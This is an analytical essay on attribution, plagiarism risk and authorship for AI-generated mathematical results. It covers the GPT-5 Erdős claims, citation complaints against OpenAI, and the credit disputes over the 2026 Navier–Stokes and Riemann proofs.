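In October 2025 Kevin Weil, OpenAI's vice president for science, wrote on X that GPT-5 had "found solutions to 10 (!) previously unsolved Erdös problems", but mathematicians had already published all ten solutions. Olson (2025) quotes the post in *OpenAI’s ‘Breakthrough’ Is a Sobering Reality Check*, a Bloomberg column.

The problems came from a website run by the mathematician Thomas Bloom. At the end of that month, the site listed 685 of its 1,105 problems as "open", which roughly means that at least one professional mathematician has looked online for a solution without finding one. According to Mentat's *The redemption proof* (2026), Bloom pointed out within days that the model had only found existing papers, and Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, called the episode embarrassing. Weil deleted the post.

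*Early science acceleration experiments with GPT-5* (2025), published the following month, describes the work accurately. GPT-5 had located published solutions to ten problems that the site didn't list as solved, and noteworthy partial progress on ten others. This was useful because people had been wasting effort on problems already solved.

Olson writes that the model passed off answers from the internet as its own. According to the later account, however, the model had found other people's papers, and the false claim was in the announcement. Weil's word "found" was accurate only if it meant locating those papers.

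### How researchers check for earlier work

Two months later, Google DeepMind tried its own system on Bloom's open problems. Feng and colleagues spent more time checking whether the correct solutions were already in the literature than on any other step, including finding errors in the proofs.

Specialists on the team read the promising solutions and consulted outside experts when unsure whether a result was new. The team then sent the solutions privately to more experts, and after posting the paper they added notes as readers pointed out earlier work. At one point they had nine apparently new solutions. That number fell to the five that *From Solvers to Research* reports, and then to four in the version of the paper dated 5 February 2026. Each time, the number fell because earlier work was found in the literature, not because of a mathematical error.

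Among the other nine of the 13 useful answers, five were published solutions that the system had found and identified as such. The remaining four were correct solutions that the system had produced and that people later found in earlier work. The team searched the records of the system's reasoning and saw no sign that it had copied those four from the published solutions. But it might have learned them in training, directly or through other papers, a risk that Feng and colleagues call "subconscious plagiarism".

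Some of the earlier solutions were very hard to find. The answer to problem 1089 was an offhand remark in a 1981 paper whose authors apparently didn't realise they had answered one of Erdős's questions. Problem 397 turned out to be a variant of a question from a 2012 Chinese selection test for the mathematical Olympiad.

Feng and colleagues say that new results by people very rarely duplicate the literature like this. They suspect that many of these solutions are so simple that a person who found one wouldn't have thought it worth publishing. If they are right, duplication should be less common among famous problems, which many specialists have followed for years.

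A community wiki started by Tao sorts AI results on the Erdős problems by their relation to earlier work. In the data to 30 June 2026, summarized in *From Solvers to Research*, 57 entries had no known precedent, 24 had one that people found afterwards, and 37 built on known work from the start. So about three in ten of the solutions that first seemed to have no precedent turned out to have one.

### An attempt to measure plagiarism

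In *All That Glitters is Not Novel*, Gupta and Pruthi (2025) looked more directly for uncredited borrowing. They gave 50 AI-written research documents to 13 specialists in language processing, the branch of computer science that deals with text. Thirty-six were new proposals written with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and 14 were examples showcased in earlier studies. In one of those studies, reviewers had rated AI proposals as more novel than human ones. Gupta and Pruthi instead told their specialists to assume plagiarism and look for the source.

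The specialists scored each document from 1 to 5. A score of 5 meant that the method matched one or two earlier papers step by step, and a 4 meant that much of it combined two or three earlier papers without credit. Gupta and Pruthi counted both as plagiarism and asked the source papers' authors to confirm each case. Of the 50 documents, 18 (36%) scored 4 or 5, and the source authors confirmed 12 (24% of the 50). One showcased proposal closely followed a 2023 paper but used new names, such as "resonance graph" for the paper's weighted adjacency matrix.

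The study included no proposals written by people, so it can't show whether AI borrows more than people do. Specialists who have been told to expect plagiarism may overestimate it, and in four cases the source authors lowered the score by at least two points. But the specialists also had limited time and may have missed some sources. Even if the 50 documents had been a random sample, the true rate could plausibly be from 14% to 37%. The results also come from a 2024 model writing proposals in another field, so they are not a reliable estimate for AI-written proofs in late 2026.

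The researchers also tested plagiarism detectors, using proposals that GPT-4o had deliberately paraphrased from 480 papers. A model given a proposal and its source side by side detected the copying about 89% of the time. Detection was less reliable when the model first had to find the source in a database, succeeding 51% or 69% of the time, depending on the model. Turnitin, a commercial service that many universities use, detected none of the 36 proposals it was given.

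### Complaints about OpenAI's August release

At the start of August 2026, two months before the October release, OpenAI published ten results by an early version of its Astra model. One improved the known limits on how densely equal balls can fill a space with very many dimensions. Miller (2026), a mathematician at Yeshiva University, wrote in *Does the inability to perform simple literature/web searches really reflect "superhuman intelligence"?* that he was impressed by the result but found one of his own ideas on the second page.

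The step used the Mellin transform, a standard way of rewriting a function in terms of powers of its variable. OpenAI's paper presented the step as the first innovation of the work, but it was already in a 2016 paper by Miller and Henry Cohn. When Miller searched Google for three of the relevant terms, the 2016 paper was the first result, though an hour later the first result was OpenAI's announcement.

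Miller wrote that OpenAI had not cited the 2016 paper. flyingpenguin's *ThanksNOTgiving*, a critical blog post, says that OpenAI's paper cites it once, but for a different, preliminary step. OpenAI may have added the citation later, since it had promised small updates. Either way, the complaint about the main step still applies.

In Scientific American's *OpenAI’s latest math breakthroughs commit research misconduct, experts say*, Miller calls the company's behaviour deliberate. In his written statement, he more cautiously suggests that either OpenAI was careless or its model can't identify its sources, and says he would like to believe the second. Carelessness seems the better explanation, since one web search was enough to identify the source. That might count as recklessness under the American policy, but nobody could judge this fairly without knowing what the people who prepared the paper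 had checked.

The second complaint was about the announcement. Another of the ten results showed that some groups are not "sofic", meaning that simpler groups can't approximate them in a particular way. Francesco Fournier-Facio of the University of Cambridge found that the main step combined ideas from papers from 2016 and 2019. He thought OpenAI's mathematicians had done their best to credit those ideas in the paper. But OpenAI originally wrote in its announcement that the problems had "seen no progress on the main result for at least a decade" (quoted on 1 August in Willison, 2026).

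OpenAI later removed that claim, but by 16 August Miller had still not received a reply. *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* now says that each result solves a long-standing problem or makes substantial progress on one. On the revised page, OpenAI takes responsibility for the proofs' correctness. It discusses attribution only as a choice between crediting people and crediting the model, and doesn't mention the mathematicians whose ideas the model used.

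### Familiar ideas in the October release

Roman Sauer, a mathematician who works on geometry and group theory, recognized his own technique in the October release. It replaces a geometric shape with a layered object from ergodic theory, the study of how systems behave on average over long periods. Sauer had used the technique in a paper with Sabine Braun, and Hannah Alpert had extended their work in another. "I am stunned," he writes in the reactions that Proofs and Prompts collected. He says that the technique and both papers "now appear" in OpenAI's solutions to problems 207 and 335, which he says could hardly be further apart.

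Sauer says, without complaint, that the papers appear in the solutions. This presumably means that OpenAI cited them, so it looks like borrowing with credit. The citations also help readers, who can learn the trick from human-written papers before they tackle a model's proof.

Another October paper openly acknowledges the earlier work it builds on. It proves that the zeta function has no zeros in part of the region where mathematicians had been unable to rule them out. According to Leech and colleagues, the paper describes its contribution as making two existing methods work together. People also do a great deal of good mathematics by combining existing methods.

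Henry Wilton calls it a "basic financial injustice" that OpenAI's valuable models learned to reason from work that mathematicians had made freely available. His complaint is about permission and payment for training data, so it would remain even if every October paper had a perfect bibliography.

For most of the release, outsiders can't tell whether the model worked from a particular source, because OpenAI disclosed few of its prompts and reasoning summaries. The three withdrawals were unrelated to citations.

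### AGMAI's citation rule

Mathematicians had been asking for better attribution since the spring. In May, an OpenAI model disproved a well-known conjecture of Erdős's. One contributor to *Remarks on the disproof of the unit distance conjecture* (2026), written after that result, called for plans to "properly acknowledge the influence of previous ideas". In June, the Leiden Declaration named missing attribution as one of five risks, according to noze's *Ten mathematical results with a Lean certificate*.

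AGMAI responded to this concern on 29 September, eight weeks after Miller's complaint, with its rule that laboratories should search the literature and cite whoever first introduced an idea, even if their model found it independently. Laboratories should do this themselves rather than leave it to mathematicians. AGMAI accepts that current models may not be able to attribute ideas as well as mathematicians do, but still expects laboratories to do their best.

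The rule's advantage is that nobody has to prove where the model got an idea. Miller thinks the model must have learned the step from his paper, and asks what else could explain the similarity. But the Mellin transform is a standard tool, and a strong model might have thought of using it without his help. Outsiders can't settle this, but under AGMAI's rule OpenAI owes him the citation either way.

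### Tracing an idea to the training data

To find out whether a model has reused other people's ideas, Mossel wants anyone who claims that an AI made a discovery to publish the model, its training code, a searchable copy of its training data and the full record of the conversation. None of the major commercial developers publishes its training data, although IBM has done so for its Granite models.

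Some tracing is possible when a model's training data are public. In 2025 the Allen Institute for AI released OLMoTrace, which finds passages in a model's answer that also occur word for word in its training data. It will miss an idea that the model has restated in new notation.

Another method, influence functions, estimates how a model's output would change if a particular document had counted for more in training. Roger Grosse and colleagues at Anthropic applied it to large models in 2023. They found that a typical answer didn't come from memorizing a handful of documents, and that in larger models the most influential documents often shared a theme with the answer but not its wording.

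Even perfect tracing could point to the wrong paper. Suppose somebody introduced an idea in 1990, and 200 later papers and three textbooks use it. Removing the 1990 paper from the training data would hardly change the model, which could learn the idea from the others. A tracing tool would therefore give the 1990 paper almost no weight, but mathematicians would cite it, because they credit whoever introduced an idea even if they learned it from a textbook. To follow that custom, a laboratory needs to search the literature for the idea's origin rather than trace the model's output to its training data.

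### Whether a search is enough

A search would have caught the problem that Miller found, but it would probably have missed the remark in the 1981 paper. Google DeepMind kept learning of earlier solutions after its experts had finished looking for them. A laboratory should therefore expect to add citations after publication. OpenAI could record them in the public history file where it logged the October withdrawals, which Retraction Watch links to.

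Laboratories could also say which databases they searched, with what terms and on what date. This would be much more informative than saying that the model found nothing, and specialists could then search what had not been covered instead of repeating the work.

But searching takes time, and AGMAI also wants results published quickly. If a specialist needed one day for each of the 372 groups of October results, ten specialists would need about seven and a half weeks. A reasonable compromise is to publish the proof promptly with a note that the literature search is incomplete, as AGMAI suggests for formalization, and not to call the result new until somebody has finished the search.

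### Whether the rule asks more of laboratories than of people

Part of the rule is ordinary practice. Under the American Mathematical Society's ethical guidelines, authors can't base a claim of independence on not knowing about a widely circulated result. Authors who learn of an earlier paper commonly add a sentence acknowledging it.

The instruction to look for "any ideas that are related" goes further. Mathematicians don't cite Newton when they use calculus, and a paper that traced every technique to its origin would have a bibliography too long to be useful. Laboratories should apply the rule only to steps that a specialist would not consider standard.

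With that limit, it is fair to expect a laboratory to search the literature more thoroughly than a person would. Most human authors have spent years in their field and know whose ideas are in circulation. A referee may notice what they missed, but the October papers had no referees. Independent rediscovery is also less convincing when the model's training probably included the earlier paper. And a company that can produce results so cheaply can afford to pay someone to check the references.

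The standard for blame should be the same, though. Nobody would accuse a mathematician of plagiarism for overlooking a remark whose own authors didn't see its importance. OpenAI deserves the same allowance, but not for overlooking a paper that comes first in a Google search for the main technique.

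## Who gets the credit: authorship and priority

Authors use citations to say where an idea came from. They put their names on a paper to claim the new result and take responsibility for it. In the autumn of 2026, famous theorems appeared under the name of a company, under the name of a model, and as the joint work of a model and a mathematician. In one case, the people involved gave conflicting accounts of what they had offered each other.

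### What credit is for

Mathematicians get credit for a theorem, not payment, and universities and prize committees award jobs, promotions and medals on the basis of that credit. The sociologist Robert Merton argued in 1957 that credit also gives researchers a reason to share their work. A discovery belongs to them only in the sense that other people recognize it as theirs, which can happen only once it is public. Whoever publishes first usually gets most of the credit, so researchers also have a reason to publish quickly.

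Crediting only the first person to prove a theorem is hard on whoever comes second, and mathematicians sometimes relax the rule. Jacques Hadamard and Charles-Jean de la Vallée Poussin share the credit for the prime number theorem, which they proved independently in 1896. Disputes are more bitter when one person supplies a tool and another uses it to complete a proof. In 1948 Atle Selberg found a new formula about primes, Paul Erdős used it to prove a fact about the gaps between them, and Selberg quickly combined his formula with Erdős's result to give an elementary proof of the prime number theorem. They couldn't agree on a joint paper and published separately.

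Authors also have duties. Most medical journals require an author to have contributed substantially, helped to write or revise the paper, approved the final version and agreed to be accountable for it. Mathematicians have the same expectations but seldom write them down. They usually list authors alphabetically, so a reader can't tell from the order of the names who did what.

### Whether a model can be an author

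The Committee on Publication Ethics, which advises journals in every field, ruled out AI authors in 2023 because a model can't take responsibility for a paper, declare a conflict of interest or sign a copyright agreement. The medical editors and arXiv adopted similar rules that year, and the *Annals of Mathematics* accepts only human authors. One of the Leiden Declaration's guidelines is to "affirm the humanity of authorship". De Toffoli and Duede report a widespread view that AI companies have not respected many of the declaration's guidelines.

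These rules are mainly about responsibility, so a journal can apply them while acknowledging that a model did all the mathematics. Mathematicians have also tolerated odd bylines before. Doron Zeilberger of Rutgers University has long listed his computer as a co-author under the name Shalosh B. Ekhad. In 1990 a refereed journal published a short proof with Ekhad as the only author, and readers knew to write to Zeilberger if they found a mistake.

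Anthropic's five-page paper giving a counterexample to the invariant subspace problem is signed "Claude, Anthropic". According to *¿Ha resuelto una inteligencia artificial el problema del subespacio invariante?* (Matemáticas y sus fronteras, 2026), a closing note states that an internal research model found the proof on 14 November. Anthropic's researchers then read and confirmed it, and worked with Claude to improve the writing.

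The paper also acknowledges a debt to a competitor and gives the date, which few human authors do. On 5 November, while working on the proof, Claude read a construction from one of OpenAI's October results. That result concerned an easier problem, about subspaces preserved by every operator that commutes with a given one. OpenAI's construction keeps its building blocks separate, whereas Claude's links copies of a block through small disturbances.

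The byline therefore correctly states who found the proof, but it doesn't name a person who will answer for it. An attempt on the same problem shows what that involves. In January 2013 Eva Gallardo and Carl Cowen announced that every such operator does have an invariant subspace. Within days somebody found a gap. Gallardo and Cowen couldn't close it, withdrew the paper themselves and promised to make no more announcements until other specialists had reviewed the work. In 2016 they published the part that survived.

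Anthropic could correct or withdraw Claude's paper, but a company's staff and priorities change. Go Check Yourself lists journal review of the paper as pending. If a journal with rules like those of the *Annals* wanted to publish it, the researchers who confirmed the argument could sign it and be accountable for it, but they would be claiming authorship of a proof that Claude found. Since Claude can't be accountable, the simplest solution is to separate credit for finding the proof from responsibility for it. The paper could state that Claude found the argument and name the people who vouch for it.

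### The programme behind both Navier–Stokes proofs

OpenAI put its own name on the Navier–Stokes paper. The European Mathematical Society noted that the paper acknowledges mathematicians and models working together, and that its strategy is closely related to one suggested by Diego Córdoba, Luis Martínez-Zoroa and Fan Zheng.

The Navier–Stokes problem asks whether a fluid that starts out moving smoothly can reach infinite speed in a finite time, called a blowup. The Euler equations describe the same fluid without friction, and researchers often work on the two together. The official problem has four versions. Proving version A or B would show that blowup never happens when no outside force acts on the fluid. Proving C or D would show that it can happen when a smooth outside force is applied.

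Martínez-Zoroa, in his 2021 dissertation, and his supervisor, Córdoba, built their method around the force, which most specialists had ignored. According to Quanta Magazine, they combine an infinite series of layers, each a well-behaved solution, into a solution that blows up. By 2023 they had done this for a version of the Euler equations. Each layer needed only a smooth force, but the combined force was rough, so the result did not meet the requirements of the Clay problem.

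Scientific American reports that Tristan Buckmaster of New York University began working on this approach with Alpöge and language models about a year before the announcements. On 15 August 2026 they obtained a blowup for the Euler equations with a smooth force, and a week later they had verified it in Lean. They planned to spend some weeks making the proof readable. Buckmaster calls the work a personal collaboration, independent of both men's employers.

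### A week in September

OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) gives the company's account. On 1 September its researchers heard rumours that somebody had resolved two Millennium problems, and they set a new internal model to work on all the open ones. Different groups of agents received different versions of each problem. About 100 agents first solved the Euler problem with no outside force. Staff then moved agents from the other Millennium problems, gave them the Euler solution and used the programming tool Codex to pass the best ideas between groups. The agents had a Navier–Stokes proof on 5 September.

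Buckmaster says that he suspected the rumour was about him, so he wrote to a mathematician at OpenAI on 3 September and said that he and Alpöge would publish soon. On 6 September he spoke to Sébastien Bubeck, an OpenAI researcher, and learned that the company had a blowup with a smooth force. This alarmed him because he knew of almost nobody else trying that route.

TNW's *OpenAI's Bubeck denies trying to cut Anthropic mathematician from credit* gives both men's accounts of the conversation. Buckmaster says Bubeck twice said he wanted Alpöge removed as an author, and made a remark about Buckmaster's career that Buckmaster took as a threat. Bubeck says they were discussing whether Buckmaster might be lead author of a rewritten version of OpenAI's proof, and that he thought an Anthropic employee shouldn't be an author of OpenAI's work. He denies ever asking to remove Alpöge's name from Alpöge's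 own work. He says he asked why anyone would risk a career on unfounded accusations, withdrew the remark at once and has since apologized for it.

Buckmaster declined OpenAI's offers. He released the Euler result and two related results just before midnight on 7 September, apologizing that one of the papers was "AI slop". OpenAI announced its Navier–Stokes proof about 12 hours later.

| Point | Standing | Basis |
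|---|---|---|
| OpenAI began after hearing rumours about a competitor | Documented | OpenAI's post and its chief executive, Sam Altman |
| Buckmaster and Alpöge were first on Euler with a smooth force | Documented | OpenAI concedes it |
| OpenAI was first to publish a proof of versions C and D | Documented | The Lean-checked release of 8 September |
| Both teams relied on Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa | Documented | Buckmaster's statement, Quanta Magazine and the European Mathematical Society |
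| Bubeck asked for Alpöge's removal from authorship | Disputed | Conflicting accounts of a private call |
| The model needed "very little human input" | Disputed | Bubeck wrote this to Alpöge; Buckmaster says it was untrue |
| The pair's drafts in Codex helped OpenAI's model | Unproven | Buckmaster raised the question but accuses nobody |

The two versions of the authorship conversation may describe the same proposal. Buckmaster recalls an offer to write up the Navier–Stokes result alone, and Bubeck recalls wanting Alpöge kept off that paper. Even by Bubeck's account, OpenAI offered credit very freely. His first message to Alpöge promised the pair "all the academic accolades" for a proof they had neither written nor read. Rewriting the proof would have been a real contribution, but nobody can transfer the credit for finding it.

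The disagreement over human input depends partly on what counts as input. OpenAI's staff gave a good deal of direction by choosing the problems, moving agents between them and combining the agents' findings. Bubeck could also be right that the staff couldn't have contributed much to the mathematics itself, since he says nobody on the team had research-level expertise in fluid dynamics.

The similarity in route is weak evidence of a leak, though Buckmaster's suspicion is understandable. Versions C and D are part of the official problem, Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa had published their method, and OpenAI's agents could read a stored copy of the internet. OpenAI first wrote that nobody had accessed specific user data for the project, but that it could not rule out that "de-identified data" from the pair's use of its products had helped to improve its models. Smithsonian Magazine quotes a firmer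 denial, apparently also from OpenAI, that Buckmaster's Codex prompts from the previous two months could have influenced the system in any way. That period includes the August breakthrough but not the whole year's work. OpenAI could answer much of the question by publishing its agents' logs and the training rules that applied to the pair's accounts.

Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa, who have the strongest claim to the method, were the calmest about credit. Charles Fefferman, who wrote the official description of the problem, called them the heroes of the story, and Buckmaster thinks Martínez-Zoroa deserves a Fields Medal. RTVE's *El "juego de ecuaciones" que acercó a matemáticos españoles* (2026) has "The method is ours" as its headline quotation and reports that OpenAI corrected itself and acknowledged Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa's contribution. Martínez-Zoroa told Quanta Magazine that it would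 have been nice to finish the problem themselves, but that he was very happy for Buckmaster.

*An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Williams, 2026) reports that on 20 November Buckmaster and Alpöge announced a Navier–Stokes result stronger than OpenAI's. The result received little attention because Alpöge announced the Riemann proof on the same day. Under the usual rule, OpenAI keeps priority for versions C and D, and Buckmaster and Alpöge get credit for whatever their theorem adds.

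### How Alpöge divides the Riemann proof

*Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes at length from Alpöge's announcement, which is unusually specific about who did what. Alpöge says he had the plan to combine two ideas from a simpler "toy" problem and guided Claude to the corresponding situation for the real one. After that, he says, Claude began to leave him "in awe".

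His example starts from an argument that Sergei Stepanov found in 1969 for a related problem about curves. To limit how many points a curve has, Stepanov built a polynomial with a zero repeated many times at every point. A polynomial of degree 1,000 has at most 1,000 zeros, counting repetitions, so if it has a tenfold zero at each point, the curve has at most 100 points. Whole numbers have no obvious equivalent of a repeated zero, so the new proof uses a chain of theta lifts, each of which imitates one repetition. For a sum over the primes up to X, Claude suggested a chain of √X lifts, which is 1,000 lifts when X is a million.

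If this account is accurate, Alpöge supplied the direction, and Claude supplied at least one decisive idea and did much of the work. Two people who worked together this way would both be authors. But Alpöge is the only source for who did what. He gives up credit by praising Claude, which makes him more believable, but his employer sells Claude and benefits from the praise. Other people could judge his account if they had the session logs.

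OpenAI also has some claim to credit. Alpöge's timeline of the discovery begins on 6 October, when OpenAI announced a result about "Stepanov determinants", and ends on 16 November. Both of Anthropic's best-known results that autumn therefore drew on work that OpenAI had published a few weeks earlier, in keeping with Merton's norm that scientists share their results.

### A human proof released early

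A few hours after Alpöge's announcement, Ravi Vakil of Stanford University, a member of AGMAI, posted a manuscript by Alessandro Masullo that claims to prove the generalized Riemann hypothesis. In *Hurried Announcement* (Vakil, 2026), he wrote that the work was "all human, with no AI". Brian Conrad, a Stanford number theorist, had been examining it for months, and it was "so far looking good". They had hoped to bring Masullo to Stanford for a year to polish the writing and show it to more specialists before announcing anything. Vakil now thought it best to release the draft, and asked people to check it, formalize it and fill any small gaps.

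Masullo says the work took him 12 years, according to EconoTimes' *Stanford Professor Releases Draft Claiming General Riemann Hypothesis Proof* (2026). The manuscript is 940 pages long. Number 10's *Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), a blog post critical of the excitement over the AI proof, quotes Conrad as saying that the manuscript was still "undergoing major revision". Mowshowitz wrote on 25 November that, according to Masullo, it was far from ready and had several problems. At that point, nobody had confirmed or refuted the claim.

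The Lean proof doesn't help Masullo's case much, because it shows that his conclusion is true but not that his argument works. If his argument works, he will have the second proof, and quite possibly the first that anyone fully understands, since nobody could yet explain the hardest part of Claude's proof.

Because of the early release, he lost the chance to present the work properly, and specialists may judge it by a draft he didn't want to publish. But the release also put on record what he had written before anyone could have studied the AI proof. A year later, he would have found it much harder to show that he had borrowed nothing.

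### Jaffe and Quinn on announcing and proving

In 1993, Arthur Jaffe and Frank Quinn, to whom Thurston was replying in his essay on proof, raised a related worry about mathematicians and physicists who announced important results based on insight, without complete proofs. If whoever announces a result gets all the credit, others have little reason to spend years proving it, and the field stalls because people can't safely use the result. Jaffe and Quinn wanted authors to label such work as incomplete, and wanted a major share of the credit to go to whoever eventually made it rigorous.

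The replies came the following year. Michael Atiyah agreed with many of their points but thought so much caution would stifle new ideas while they were still rough. Thurston objected to the emphasis on credit for theorems. He compared mathematics to soccer, in which one or two players score but nobody thinks the rest of the team wasted its time. Saunders Mac Lane wrote that mathematics usually proceeds from intuition through trial, error and conjecture to proof.

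The Riemann proof reverses that sequence. It was rigorous from the start, and the intuition is still missing. Taken literally, Jaffe and Quinn's rule would give nearly all the credit to Alpöge and Claude, who did the rigorous work, and little to anyone who explains it. But they proposed the rule because the people who do the remaining work need a reward, and the remaining work is now explanation. That reasoning supports reserving a large share of the credit for people such as Rubinstein and Holtz, or for Cătălin Badea, who has already published a walkthrough of Claude's invariant subspace construction.

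The comparison is limited because in 1993 the missing work could show that the original claim was false. Holding back some of the credit therefore also protected everyone else. An explanation can't overturn a theorem that several kernels have accepted, so the finder can be credited with the theorem immediately and the explainers can also be credited later. The original rule fits Masullo's manuscript better. If others have to repair large parts of it, they should get a major share of the credit for the finished proof.

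### Three ways to divide the credit

The mathematicians who met at Harvard in October made two suggestions that apply to these disputes. Harvard CMSA recommends that large groups list each person's role, as laboratory scientists do, under headings such as investigation, analysis, validation, writing and funding. It also proposes crediting partial progress that an AI has overtaken.

A blunter proposal would give no credit for running a prompt. The Harvard group would only give less weight to being first, especially where AI can supply the argument "with relatively little work". The Navier–Stokes case shows how the three approaches differ.

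| | List the roles | Credit partial progress | No credit for a prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa | Absent from the list, because they didn't work on OpenAI's paper | Substantial credit for the method | Unaffected |
| Buckmaster and Alpöge | Absent from OpenAI's paper, listed on their own | Credit for Euler, although OpenAI went further | Credit for the mathematical guidance they gave their models |
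| OpenAI's staff | Listed for organizing the agents, checking and funding | None, because they reached the full result | None for the first prompts, perhaps some for directing the search |
| OpenAI's model | Entered under "investigation", if the list allows a model | Not covered | Not covered |

The biggest disagreement is over Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa. A list of roles covers only the people who worked on a paper, so the two men who invented the approach would appear only in its bibliography. If mathematicians credited partial progress properly, Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa would rank near the top. The Clay institute's rules are closer to crediting partial progress, since they let a prize committee recognize earlier work.

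The proposals also differ on how to credit OpenAI's staff. A list of roles would record everything they did, including spending several million dollars on computing. Under the third approach, that spending shouldn't count as mathematical work. But "relatively little work" is an awkward test here, because nobody outside the company could have run the same prompt at any price.

None of the three is enough alone, but they can be combined. Authors could list each contributor's role, including the model's, and state in the introduction whose research programme the paper completes. Hiring committees could then give little weight to prompting the model and a good deal to developing the programme.

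The third proposal is easiest to apply when one person asks one question. Scientific American's *An amateur just solved a 60-year-old math problem* describes Liam Price, a 23-year-old with no advanced training in mathematics, who got ChatGPT to prove an Erdős conjecture using a method no person had thought of. Price deserves thanks for asking, and credit for any checking or explaining he did, but a department shouldn't treat the proof as evidence that he can do research.

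Mathematicians can already credit this kind of help in the acknowledgments. In July, Alpöge announced that the Jacobian conjecture, a problem almost 90 years old, was false. He thanked a friend named Akhil "for asking about it", according to The Week's *Mathematicians are buzzing about AI's solution to a math mystery*. He also thanked the model, Fable, for working during the World Cup final.
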